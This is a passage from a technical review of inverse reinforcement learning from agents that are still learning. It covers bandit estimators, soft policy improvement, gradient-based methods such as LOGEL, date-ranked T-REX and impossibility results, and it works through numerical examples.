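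The error for each protocol fell as the search went on. Guo and colleagues also compared estimates for a protocol that gave similar lifetimes in two temperature regimes. The estimate was more accurate in the low-temperature regime, where the expected lifetimes of all the protocols lay between 901 and 962 cycles, than in the high-temperature regime, where they ranged from 573 to 1,208. When the protocols' lifetimes are close together, the learner has to test each protocol more often. A similar test on genes involved in virus replication used 100, 200 or 400 genes at a time, and the number had little effect on the error for the gene they tracked.

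In these tests the learner was always a program running the algorithm that the observer assumed. Guo and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for planned experiments, where algorithms such as upper confidence bounds are standard. It is much less reasonable for people making everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch.

In the cases so far, trying one arm reveals nothing about another, which is why accuracy improves so slowly. Guha, James and colleagues remove that restriction in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*. Each arm has a list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. A viewer's taste in films, for example, is one list of weights, and every film helps to estimate it. The learner uses phased elimination, which resembles successive elimination but has phases that double in length. The observer selects arms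 that the learner dropped in the last phase, estimates their rewards from the threshold for dropping them, and fits the weights by least squares. It chooses arms whose features point in different directions, because similar arms would make the fit unstable.

The error shrinks in proportion to T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)), where ω describes how smooth the set of options is around the best one. If ω is 2, the error falls as T^(−1/4), so a run 16 times as long halves it. With separate arms and an efficient learner, the same improvement took a run of 10¹⁶ rounds. As ω grows, the rate approaches 1/√T, the best possible. However, the observer in this analysis also knows which options were still under consideration in each phase, which a list of choices may not include. Guha and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender built from MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, and estimated users' tastes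 from the films the recommender chose. Because the learner was the recommender, the test does not show whether an observer could estimate a viewer's tastes from the viewer's own choices.

### Learners who choose at random

People often vary their choices at random while they explore, and Guo and colleagues left randomised learners as an open problem. Petriconi and colleagues address it by estimating how large the learner believes each gap to be at a given moment, instead of how large it actually is. For the canteen diner who abandoned a good dish after one bad serving, a perfect estimate would show that the diner thought the dish was bad. The learner's beliefs determine its choices, and Petriconi and colleagues argue that, without further information, those choices can reveal nothing else about the rewards.

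Their method covers learners similar to Thompson sampling, which choose an arm more often when they believe it is better or are less certain that it is worse. In one version, the probability of choosing an arm is

q = Φ((μ − κ)/σ)

where μ is the learner's estimate of the arm's reward, σ is its uncertainty about that estimate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. An observer who knows q can apply the inverse of Φ and multiply by σ to obtain μ − κ. Subtracting the result for one arm from the result for another removes κ and leaves the gap that the learner believes in. The observer can calculate σ from the number of trials if it knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the amount of noise in the rewards.

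For example, suppose that the program is equally uncertain about both headlines, with σ = 0.1, and shows A with probability 0.7. Its estimates must then favour A by about 0.105. If the rival's estimate of that probability could be off by 0.01 in either direction, the gap lies between 0.099 and 0.111. Once the program shows A with probability 0.99, the same error allows any gap from 0.41 upwards. A nearly deterministic learner behaves in almost the same way whether it estimates the other headline to be moderately worse or far worse. The observer therefore has to rely on the rounds in which the learner is still undecided, and these become rarer as it learns.

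The observer also has to estimate q, which it cannot do from a single choice. If the learner updates its beliefs only between batches of choices, the observer can estimate q by counting how often the learner picks each arm within a batch. Petriconi and colleagues simulated this with batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 choices in runs of 20,000. Larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities but made the learner slower to use what it had learned. When they tested the method on Thompson sampling and two other randomised rules, they gave the observer the exact probabilities. People are unlikely to make 500 choices without learning from them, so applying the method to people would require another way to estimate q. Petriconi and colleagues suggest fitting a model of how the probabilities change over time.

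### When the observer sees the outcomes

Giles and Chan study an observer with more information, who sees the result of each action but does not know how much the demonstrator likes it. In their simplest example, action A normally produces an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε the outcomes are switched. The demonstrator prefers either apples or bananas, and the observer initially considers both equally likely. Giles and Chan measure how much the observer learns about this preference in bits of mutual information, the average reduction in its uncertainty, where one bit is enough to identify the preference with certainty.

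Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and the demonstrator uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. A learner starts with an estimate of zero for each action and, after trying one, replaces that action's estimate with the reward it received. Its first choice is random and reveals nothing about its preference. If it chooses A and gets an apple, it will choose A again with probability 0.88 if it prefers apples and 0.12 if it prefers bananas. The second choice gives the observer about 0.47 bits of information about the preference. That amount does not depend on ε, because the learner reacts to the fruit it got and the observer saw which fruit that was.

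An expert knows ε and compares the average results of the two actions. When actions are reliable, it picks the better one with probability 0.98, and each choice carries about 0.87 bits of information. If 40 per cent of outcomes are switched, the better action is worth 0.2 on average and the other −0.2. The expert then picks the better one with probability 0.69, and each choice carries about 0.11 bits. Giles and Chan compare demonstrations of two choices each, and these values give the following totals for them.

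| Outcomes switched | Expert, two choices | Learner, two choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 40 per cent | 0.20 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50 per cent | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

At 50 per cent, the actions make no difference to the result, and the expert knows it. The learner does not, so it repeats whatever it did before a pleasant result and avoids whatever it did before an unpleasant one. These choices reveal its preference only because it wrongly concludes that its actions affect the result. The observer must also see which fruit the learner gets. The learner is equally likely to repeat its first choice whichever fruit it prefers, so its actions alone would not reveal its preference.

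### Separating rewards that produce the same expert

Giles and Chan then designed an environment, with four states and three actions, in which an expert's behaviour reveals nothing about which of four candidate rewards is true. They applied reward shaping to one reward function three times, which gave four candidates that all produce the same expert behaviour. Seeing 500 trajectories from an expert did not help the observer identify the true reward. With a learner and β = 5, the observer's probability for the true reward converged to 1. Giles and Chan ran this comparison ten times.

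Shaping affects this experiment's learner but not an expert because it changes the learner's estimates only for actions the learner has tried. The learner used direct evaluation, which moves each estimate towards the total reward that followed the action, and all its estimates started at zero. Suppose an action is worth 2 and shaping subtracts 10 from the value of every action in that state. An expert's ranking of the actions stays the same. A learner that has tried only that action estimates its value at 2 without shaping and −8 with it, while its estimates for the untried actions stay at zero in both cases. It therefore tends to repeat the action without shaping and to try a different one with shaping.

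The observer can therefore tell the candidates apart only because it knows the learner's initial estimates. If the learner with the shaped reward had started with an estimate of −10 for every action in that state, its choices would have matched those of the unshaped learner throughout. An observer that did not know the initial estimates could not tell whether the learner had an unusual reward or unusual expectations. A real person's initial expectations are usually as hidden as their reward.

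### When the expert is more informative

When the observer had the correct model in the five-by-five grid, the Q-learner could be more informative than the expert at β = 2. The expert was more informative at β = 10, when demonstrators make few errors. Slippery ground reduced what the expert revealed, as in the fruit example, but appeared to increase what the Q-learner revealed. Giles and Chan suspect that this increase is partly because the Q-learner took longer to settle and changed its behaviour more often along the way. The direct-evaluation learner was less affected by the slipperiness and generally revealed less than the Q-learner.

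Direct evaluation also produced a spike of information early in the demonstrations. When the learner has had only a few experiences, the observer can more easily connect a change in behaviour to the experience that caused it. Later, each new trajectory has little influence on any one decision. The earliest trajectories also mislead an observer with the wrong model the most, so modelling the learning correctly matters most there.

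Giles and Chan ran a broader test on randomly generated environments with three to six states, two actions and 16 candidate reward functions. A single trajectory from the Q-learner carried less information than one from the expert, but the Q-learner had revealed more in total after 200 trajectories in every experiment, and in most it moved ahead within the first 30. An expert gives much the same demonstration each time, so the observer soon learns little from repeats. A learner changes its behaviour in response to each result, and those changes reveal its preferences among many different trajectories, including some that an expert would avoid.

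Reducing the demonstrators' errors, by raising β, had a similar effect in these environments. Each trajectory generally carried more information, but the total information was generally lower. A demonstrator who nearly always takes the best path makes that path clear, but gives the observer few chances to learn how good the alternatives are.

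## How is a reward recovered from a sequence of improving policies?

If someone learning a board game switches from one opening move to another, the new move probably gets them more of what they want. Several methods of inverse reinforcement learning use this idea. They compare the learner's policy, or its performance, at different times and assume that the changes were improvements. Unlike the methods for bandits, they also work in problems with many states, where a move can matter mainly for what it makes possible later.

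Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) introduced the problem in *Learning from a Learner* with a story about such a game. Alice learns it by playing against her grandfather while her friend Bob watches. Bob speaks no Japanese, so nobody can explain the rules to him. Jacq and colleagues ask whether he could work out the aim of the game from Alice's progress and then play better than her.

### Recovering the reward from one improvement

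Their method assumes that the learner wants reward but also values some randomness in its choices. It maximises total reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, which is highest when the learner picks every action equally often. The soft Q-value of an action is its Q-value with these future bonuses included. To improve, the learner works out the soft Q-values of its current policy π₁ and adopts a new policy π₂:

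π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α, except that Q is the value of an action if the person then continues with the old policy, rather than acting perfectly. The model can therefore represent a beginner who undervalues an opening that leads to a good endgame because they can't yet play endgames.

The observer can reverse the improvement in four steps.

1. Take logarithms, which gives α log π₂(a | s) = Q(s, a) − c(s), where c(s) is the same for every action in the state.
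2. Reward shaping also shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, so α log π₂ is the soft Q-value of π₁ for some shaped version of the true reward, R̄.
3. A soft Q-value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected soft Q-value and bonus at the next step. Therefore α log π₂(a | s) = R̄(s, a) + γ E[α log π₂(a′ | s′) − α log π₁(a′ | s′)], where the old policy picks a′.
4. The average of log π₁ − log π₂ under the old policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π₁ from π₂. It measures how much the policy changed in that state and is zero if it did not change.

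Rearranging gives the reward:

R̄(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγ E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) at s′]

Suppose the game has only one position and two moves, α is 0.5, and the new policy picks the moves with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Both moves lead back to the same position, so the KL term is the same for both. The first move's reward is therefore higher by 0.5 × log(0.8/0.2), or about 0.69.

The KL term matters when moves lead to different positions. Suppose a learner can end the game immediately with a reward of 0, or play on to a second position where one move earns 1.1 and the other earns 0. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the learner starts by choosing at random in both positions. Playing on is then worth 0.9 × (0.55 + 0.35), or about 0.81, where 0.55 is the average reward at the second position and 0.35 is the bonus for randomness. After one improvement, the learner plays on with probability 0.83 and, at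 the second position, chooses the move that earns 1.1 with probability 0.90.

The first term of the formula gives 0.81, the advantage of playing on for a beginner. The KL term adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.51, or 0.23, for a total of 1.04, the advantage for a player who has finished learning. An observer that optimises the recovered reward plays on with probability 0.89 and does better than the learner it watched. An observer that copied the learner would play on with probability 0.83.

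Jacq and colleagues checked the formula on a small grid with rewards and penalties. A random policy scored −19.7, and a single soft improvement raised the score to 0.72. From these two policies, the observer computed a reward whose optimal policy scored 5.68, the highest possible. This required knowing both policies exactly, as well as α, γ and how the grid worked. An error in α is the least serious, because it multiplies every recovered reward by the same number.

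### Working from recordings

In practice, an observer sees only actions, so Jacq and colleagues fit a policy to each batch of recorded actions and estimate how far each policy diverges from the next. Each pair of consecutive policies then gives a separate estimate of the reward, which includes an unknown shaping term. The last stage fits one reward function to all the pairs, with a different shaping term for each. In large environments this fit tends to get stuck on rewards that do not generalise to new states, so the observer starts it from a reward chosen to reproduce the last policy in the sequence.

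On the same grid, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer 1,000 state-action pairs after each update and varied how the learner learned. The observer always assumed soft improvements with α = 0.7, although the true value was 0.3.

| How the learner improved | Updates | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
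| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Soft value iteration is a related method that updates the values directly. For the random improvements, Jacq and colleagues mixed the uniform policy with the optimal one in random proportions. The observer did better than three of the learners and slightly worse than the Q-learner, though that gap was small compared with the variation between runs. The observer could therefore recover a useful reward even when it was wrong about how the learner improved. But all four learners improved overall, so the experiment provides little evidence about learners who don't.

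A second set of tests used simulated robots and a learner trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Jacq and colleagues scaled the scores so that the first policy the observer saw counted as 0 and the last as 1. After training on the recovered reward, the observer scored 1.54 with a robot arm called Reacher, 1.40 with the two-legged HalfCheetah and 1.53 with the four-legged Ant. Standard methods that learned from near-optimal experts scored between 0.80 and 1.15, but they were measured against those experts, who are harder to beat than the half-trained learner used as the benchmark here.

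With Hopper, a one-legged robot, the observer scored −0.99, meaning it did worse than the learner's first observed policy by about as much as the learner had improved on that policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot's frequent early falls caused this. A fall ends the attempt, and the observer may have inferred that falling was rewarded.

### Recovering the reward from gradient steps

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes instead that the learner adjusts its policy in small steps, each in the direction that would raise its expected reward fastest. Its method, LOGEL, also requires a list of features that might matter to the learner, such as time, comfort and crashes for a driver. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the observer has to find the weights.

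Let θ be the parameters of the policy and ψ(θ) the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. The expected reward is then ω · ψ(θ), where ω is the list of weights, and each learning step has the form

θ₂ = θ₁ + h ∇ψ(θ₁) ω

Here h is the step size and ∇ψ is a matrix that shows how each feature total responds to each parameter. If the observer knows everything except the weights ω, the equation is linear in ω, and the observer can solve for them by least squares using the parameter changes from every step.

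In a state with two actions, a policy can be described by one parameter θ, the logarithm of the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's. If p is the probability of the first action, the gradient of expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between the two actions. When the actions are equally likely, θ = 0 and the gradient is a quarter of that difference. If a gradient step of size 0.1 from there raises θ by 0.02, then 0.02 = 0.1 × 0.25 × difference, so the first action's reward is 0.8 higher than the second's.

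In the same example, the problem becomes hard when the observer must estimate the policies. A change of 0.02 in θ raises the probability of the first action from 0.5 to only 0.505. With 1,000 recorded choices from each policy, the estimated difference in reward would typically be off by about 3.6, over four times the true difference. Reducing the error to a tenth of the true difference would take about two million choices from each policy.

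Watching for longer is far more efficient. After 50 steps of the same size, the learner would pick the better action with probability 0.72. An observer that knew the number of steps could then estimate the difference to within about 11 per cent from 1,000 choices at the start and 1,000 at the end.

If the observer does not know the step sizes, LOGEL alternates between solving for the weights with the step sizes fixed and solving for each step size with the weights fixed, until both stop changing. In the one-state example, the observer can learn only the product of the step size and the difference, because a step of 0.2 and a difference of 0.4 would produce the same change in θ. With several features, the observer can still learn how important each is relative to the others.

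### How large the error can be

Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the weights when the observer knows the policy parameters and step sizes but has to estimate ∇ψ from recordings. Leaving out constants and a factor for the confidence level, the bound is

error ≤ (M/λ) × √(dq/n) × (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq))

The policy has d parameters and the reward has q features. The observer has n trajectories from each policy and sees m learning steps. M is an upper bound on the size of ∇ψ, and λ is larger when the data separate the features better.

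Quadrupling the number of trajectories halves the bound. Extra learning steps help less, because m appears in only one of the two terms in the last bracket. With four parameters and five features, going from one step to ten lowers the bracket from 6.2 to 5.0, and no number of steps can bring it below 4.5. The remaining 4.5 comes from noise in the estimated gradients, which least squares does not average out. Ramponi and colleagues found no sign that this remainder mattered in their experiments.

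A second bound covers the harder case in which the observer must also estimate the policies. It applies to a single step of known size and to policies that choose actions from a normal distribution. Again without constants, it is

error ≤ (M + M_S² M_R)/σ × 1/√(nκ)

M_S and M_R limit the sizes of the state features and reward features, and κ is larger when the learner visits more varied states. The important quantity is σ, the smallest singular value of ∇ψ. It is close to zero if two features nearly always rise and fall together. If every change that made a driver faster also made the ride rougher by the same proportion, the observer could not tell whether the driver wanted speed or disliked comfort.

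### LOGEL with learners that do not follow the gradient

The main test of LOGEL used a grid with five kinds of area, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. LOGEL recovered these weights from a single learning step when it was given the policy parameters and enough trajectories. With only five trajectories of 20 moves from each policy, it recovered them by combining several steps.

Ramponi and colleagues then made the observer estimate everything and compared LOGEL with Jacq and colleagues' older method on four learners, one that followed the gradient and three that used Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. LOGEL recovered the reward weights of all four. The older method failed on the gradient learner and needed more steps than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration. This partly contradicts the first table, where the older method seemed to depend little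 on how the learner learns.

In the robot tests, the learner used PPO, whose updates do not follow the plain gradient. The observers used updates 10 to 20 because the earlier ones were too noisy. LOGEL found a good reward for both Hopper and Reacher, although training on the Reacher reward was slow. The older method failed on Hopper again. However, LOGEL started with features suited to the task. For Hopper, where the task was to move forward quickly, these were the distance moved since the last step and the squared size of the action. The older method had to learn a neural network from scratch.

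A preliminary driving test in the supplement by Ramponi and colleagues shows why a small error in the weights can matter. A simulated car had to enter a busier road at a crossroads, using rules it improved over ten updates.

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
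| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

The true and recovered rewards both put nearly all their weight on crashes, and Ramponi and colleagues describe the two sets of weights as quite similar. But a crash counts as much as about 590 time steps of delay under the true weights and only about 24 under the recovered ones. A car that optimised the recovered reward might accept a much higher risk of crashing to save time.

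### Ranking attempts by date

An observer can also ignore how the learner updates its policy and assume only that later attempts tend to be better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested this assumption with a variant of T-REX, a method that learns from attempts ranked from worst to best. T-REX requires only the states the demonstrator passed through, not its actions.

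A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the observer adds up these rewards over each attempt. If the totals for two attempts are 2 and 3, the model gives the second attempt a probability of e³/(e² + e³), or 0.73, of being better. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the ranking as closely as possible. A reward of zero everywhere, which the standard observer cannot rule out, gives every attempt the same total, so it cannot explain the ranking.

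Brown and colleagues trained a PPO learner on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and recorded one attempt after every five training updates. They kept only the weakest attempts, such as the worst 9, 12 or 18 for Hopper. When these were ranked by true reward, T-REX outperformed the best of them in every HalfCheetah and Hopper test, but did worse than the best one in the Ant test with 40 attempts. Brown and colleagues then repeated the tests with the attempts ranked in the order the learner made them. The results were comparable in most cases, and T-REX beat two imitation methods in every case except that Ant test.

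T-REX can learn from a ranking that contains some errors. Brown and colleagues ranked the nine weakest Hopper attempts correctly, then randomly swapped neighbouring ones. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of the pairs, or roughly five of the 36. For Atari games, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched pairs of attempts and judged which was better. Their combined rankings were right for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of eight games, compared with seven when the rankings were perfect.

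Ranking demonstrations by date can fail in ways that random swaps do not reproduce, because anything else that changes over time will also look desirable. If a novice driver practises in spring and improves through the summer, the observer may conclude that the driver likes dry roads. Ramponi and colleagues also tried T-REX on their PPO learners with demonstrations ranked by date, and it found a good reward for Hopper but not for Reacher.

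High scores by the trained program are also weak evidence that the observer has recovered the reward. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the best demonstration scored 800 and the program trained by T-REX averaged over 32,000. But the learned reward was a poor predictor of the true scores of better attempts. The program had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. In the game Hero, the trained program scored zero, although the best demonstration scored over 13,000.

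### Later methods

Research since then has mostly extended the first two approaches. *Multiagent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) adapts the soft improvement model to several agents learning at once, and the rewards it recovered correlated highly with the true ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difficulty of estimating the learner's changing policies from only a few trajectories, which the example of the 0.02 change showed to be serious.

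*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2020) takes a different approach to learners that follow gradients. A chapter of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the method. The observer sees noisy gradients from several learners that started at random points, but cannot choose where they measure them. It keeps its own point and moves it using the observed gradients, giving more weight to those measured near that point and adding random noise to each move.

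In the long run, the observer's point visits each parameter setting θ with a frequency proportional to exp(R(θ)), where R(θ) is the learner's expected reward at that setting. If the point visits one setting e (about 2.7) times as often as another, the expected reward there is higher by 1. The observer therefore needs no list of features. But it recovers only how well each parameter setting performs, and it cannot get the gradients from an ordinary record of someone's choices.

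The observer also needs gradients from many different places, which a learner that heads straight for its goal does not supply. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore assumes that the learners add noise to their steps and restart from random points, both to find the best setting and to generate informative gradients. An engineer could build a program that learns this way, but the assumption is even further from how people learn.

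### Do people improve in this way?

The usual objection to these methods is that people neither improve steadily nor follow gradients. Ramponi and colleagues raise the first point against Jacq and colleagues, arguing that people make mistakes as they learn and sometimes get worse. In response to the second, they cite a 2014 review of research on human behaviour as some evidence that human learning resembles gradient-based methods, and they point to LOGEL's success with other kinds of learner. Jacq and colleagues likewise rely on their tests with different algorithms, but they do not claim to have solved the general problem, and they suggest trying other models of improvement.

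Ramponi and colleagues' preprint describes LOGEL as "less affected" when a learner does not constantly improve, and the published version strengthens this to "not affected". The stronger claim holds when a learner follows the gradient but takes too long a step and ends up with a worse policy, because LOGEL would still interpret the step correctly. But people also get worse because they are tired, forget what they learned or try something out, and those changes do not follow the gradient.

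Even so, a single setback may have little effect on the recovered reward. Suppose a learner with one position and two moves picks the better move with probability 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.7. With α = 0.5, Jacq and colleagues' formula puts the advantage of that move at 0.69 after the first change and 0.42 after the second, so the sign is right both times. LOGEL cannot fit the second change, because a gradient step in this problem always makes the better move more likely. But if it also estimates the step sizes, which cannot be negative, it can give the setback a size close to zero and infer the reward from the first change. Ranking the policies by date would put the third above the second, which is one wrong pair out of three.

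These experiments don't show how well the methods work with human learners. The learners in both papers' tests were programs, as was the learner in Brown and colleagues' tests that ranked demonstrations by date. Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on recordings of human novices playing five Atari games, and it beat the best recording in three of them, but they ranked the recordings by true score, not by date.

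A lasting mistake is a more serious problem than a temporary one. The canteen diner who gives up the better dish after one bad serving changes policy once and then keeps to it. Jacq and colleagues' formula, LOGEL and a ranking by date would all count that change as an improvement and assign the other dish a higher reward. They assume that a learner's policy moves towards what is more rewarding, but the diner could respond only to the one serving they had.

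## What can be inferred if we know only that the learner succeeds in the end?

If we know only that a learner eventually does well, we can infer what they like best, but not how much they like anything else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this without assuming a particular learning algorithm. An observer rarely knows how a person learns, but might reasonably assume that someone who has commuted to the same office for years has found a good way to get there.

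Even this assumption can be false, as it is for the canteen diner who gives up the better dish for good.

### Two learners and three measures of error

Suppose a commuter chooses between the train, the bus and a bicycle every morning. The observer sees each choice but not how the journey went, and re-estimates the reward function each day. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner.

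A no-regret learner's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T. If f(T) is √T, for example, the commuter loses at most 0.1 per morning on average over 100 mornings and 0.01 over 10,000. The commuter can use any method that meets this bound.

A Boltzmann learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, but uses its current estimates of the rewards instead of the true ones. The estimates approach the truth in the sense that their errors, summed over all T choices, are also at most some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. This learner keeps making mistakes even after its estimates are correct. If β is 2 and one of two options is better by 1, it continues to choose the worse one 12 per cent of the time, so it is not a no-regret learner.

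Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways:

- Best action: how much reward someone would lose by always taking the action that the observer currently thinks is best.
- Boltzmann policy: the KL divergence between the choice probabilities that the estimated and true rewards would produce.
- Reward values: the largest error in the estimated reward of any action.

The observer's total error is the sum of its errors over all T steps. The observer succeeds if this total grows more slowly than T, because its average error then falls to zero. It matters little whether the observer has to make an estimate at every step or only at the end, since an estimate picked at random from a sequence with a low average error has a low expected error.

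| | Best action | Boltzmann policy | Reward values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret learner | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann learner | Conjectured | Conjectured | Possible |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the same answers for problems with one state and problems with many, but their argument about the best action has a gap when there are many states.

### Predicting the best action

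The observer can predict a no-regret learner's best action by naming the learner's most recent action. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. On the first morning, the observer guesses and loses at most 1. On each later morning, it names the commuter's previous choice and loses exactly what the commuter lost by making it. The observer's total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T). If the commuter's regret over 1,000 mornings is 40, the observer loses at most 41. The observer doesn't need to know f or anything about how the commuter learns.

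For problems with many states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that the observer predict the learner's last action in each state. They state a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states, and say that the same proof works. But the proof fails when a mistake is irreversible.

Suppose a student picks one of two courses on the first day of a 100-day term and cannot switch. One course is worth 1 on each of the remaining 99 days and the other is worth nothing. A student who picks the good course has no regret. The observer must make its first prediction before seeing the student choose, and its error is measured by following its predictions from the start of the term, so a wrong first guess leads to the wrong course and a loss of 99. The stated bound would be 3, because there are three states (undecided and one for each course).

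With one state, a wrong guess loses the observer at most 1 unit of reward and doesn't affect what the observer can earn the next day. With many states, the proof needs some limit on how much reward a single wrong step can lose. A student who didn't know which course was better would also risk a large regret, but the definition of a no-regret learner doesn't require the learner to start out ignorant.

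### Why the other values stay hidden

Suppose the commuter takes the train every morning. The train could be worth 1 and the two alternatives 0, or all three could be worth 1/3. The commuter has no regret in either case, so both rewards fit the record perfectly. Fixing the average reward by convention doesn't separate them, because both add up to the same total.

The value of the train differs by 2/3 between the rewards. However long the observer watches, its estimate of that value each morning is therefore wrong by at least 1/3 under one of them.

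Abdel Sadek and colleagues then extend this result from rewards to Boltzmann policies. They use the fact that the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities is at least half the squared distance between them. But their earlier result is about the distance between rewards, and rewards that are far apart don't always produce policies that are far apart. For example, a reward of 0 for every option is far from a reward of 10 for every option, but both produce the same choice probabilities.

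The conclusion is still correct, because the commuter's two possible rewards produce different policies. With β = 2, a Boltzmann-rational commuter would take the train with probability 0.79 if only the train had value and 0.33 if all three options were equal. Any policy the observer predicts has a KL divergence of at least about 0.12 from one of these two policies, so the observer's total error grows in proportion to time.

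This is consistent with the results of Guo and colleagues, whose estimators recover the size of each gap because the observer knows the learner's algorithm. The impossibility result is that for any method of inference there is some no-regret learner on which it fails. If the observer knew that the commuter used successive elimination, the two rewards would lead to different records. The observer in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* also knows that its learners follow noisy gradients. An observer that could pay the commuter to try the bus would also have other ways to learn the bus's value.

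### Averaging the choices of a Boltzmann learner

A Boltzmann learner gives the observer more information because it never stops trying worse options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count how often the learner has chosen each action and find the rewards that would make a Boltzmann-rational expert choose with the same frequencies. If p(a) is the proportion of choices that went to action a, the estimate is

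R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all actions)

This sets the average reward to zero. With two actions, the estimated gap between their rewards is log(p₁/p₂)/β. The same calculation made the standard observer so confident about the wrong dish in the canteen, but it works here because we assume the learner's estimates converge, which rules out a learner who gets stuck.

The estimate has two sources of error. The observer sees a limited number of random choices, so the proportions differ by chance from the learner's probabilities. The observer's average also includes the learner's early choices, which reflect its mistaken estimates.

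For example, suppose the commuter has two options, the train is better by 1, and β is 2. The commuter chooses at random for the first 100 mornings. After that, the commuter knows the true values and so takes the train with probability 0.88. The table shows the average proportion of mornings on the train and the gap in value the observer would infer from it.

| Choices seen | Train | Estimated gap | Typical chance error |
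|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 84.3% | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 87.7% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

After 1,000 choices, most of the error comes from the 100 random mornings. That error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of choices, while chance error shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so the two are about the same size after 10,000 choices. An observer that knew when the commuter had finished learning could discard the first 100 choices, but the method does not assume this knowledge.

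Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in the reward values after n choices is at most about

(1/κ) × [(2/β) √(2 log(2mT/δ) / n) + f(n)/n]

Here m is the number of actions. The square-root term covers chance error, and f(n)/n covers the learner's mistakes. κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the record or once the learner knows the true rewards. If the learner's mistakes grow like √T and κ does not become too small, both terms add up to roughly √T over the whole run.

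The bound is very loose. In the example, the true values are 0.5 and −0.5 once their average is set to zero, and κ is about 0.12. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 1.7 after 1,000 choices, which is larger than the gap of 1 between the values, and 0.48 after 10,000. The actual error due to the random mornings is only about 0.08 after 1,000 choices and 0.01 after 10,000, because each value is off by half the error in the gap.

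Rare actions make the bound much worse. If an option is worse by 3 instead of 1, the commuter takes it only 0.25 per cent of the time, and 1/κ is about 400. This partly reflects a real difficulty in estimating the gap. In 1,000 choices, the observer would see this option two or three times, and the difference between two and three changes the estimated gap by 0.2. If the commuter chose both options equally often, one extra choice would change the estimate by only 0.002.

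If there is an action the learner has never taken, the formula contains the logarithm of zero and gives no estimate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore count errors only after the learner has tried every action. They note that if there are many actions, such as all the films on a streaming service, this may leave out a long period. For problems with many states, they apply the same estimator in each state and give less weight to errors in states that the learner rarely visits.

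### The open conjectures

The conjectured entries in the table of results are odd, because a good estimate of every reward value should also identify the best action. If every estimated value is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimated value is at most 2e worse than the best one, and the KL divergence between the policies is at most 2βe. With one state, the averaging estimator therefore already succeeds on all three measures once the learner has tried every action.

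It is still unknown whether there is a bound that does not get worse when some actions are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that, with one state, some method keeps the total KL divergence to about β√(mT). For many states, they conjecture a bound of β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. They also say that a bound on the KL divergence would give a bound of the same order on the loss from picking the wrong action as best. However, their proof supports this only if the constant can depend on the rewards. Otherwise, a KL bound of √T would give a loss bound of about T^(3/4), which still grows more slowly than T.

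### How much a click is worth

The observer cannot value the commuter's bus journey because it doesn't know what would have happened if the commuter had taken the bus. In some markets, the observer can calculate the result of each alternative. For example, a search engine auctions the advertising positions on its results page each time someone enters a query. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and higher bids generally win more prominent positions. In the common generalised second-price (GSP) auction, each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine's operator can rerun past auctions with a different bid, but doesn't know how much a click is worth to the advertiser.

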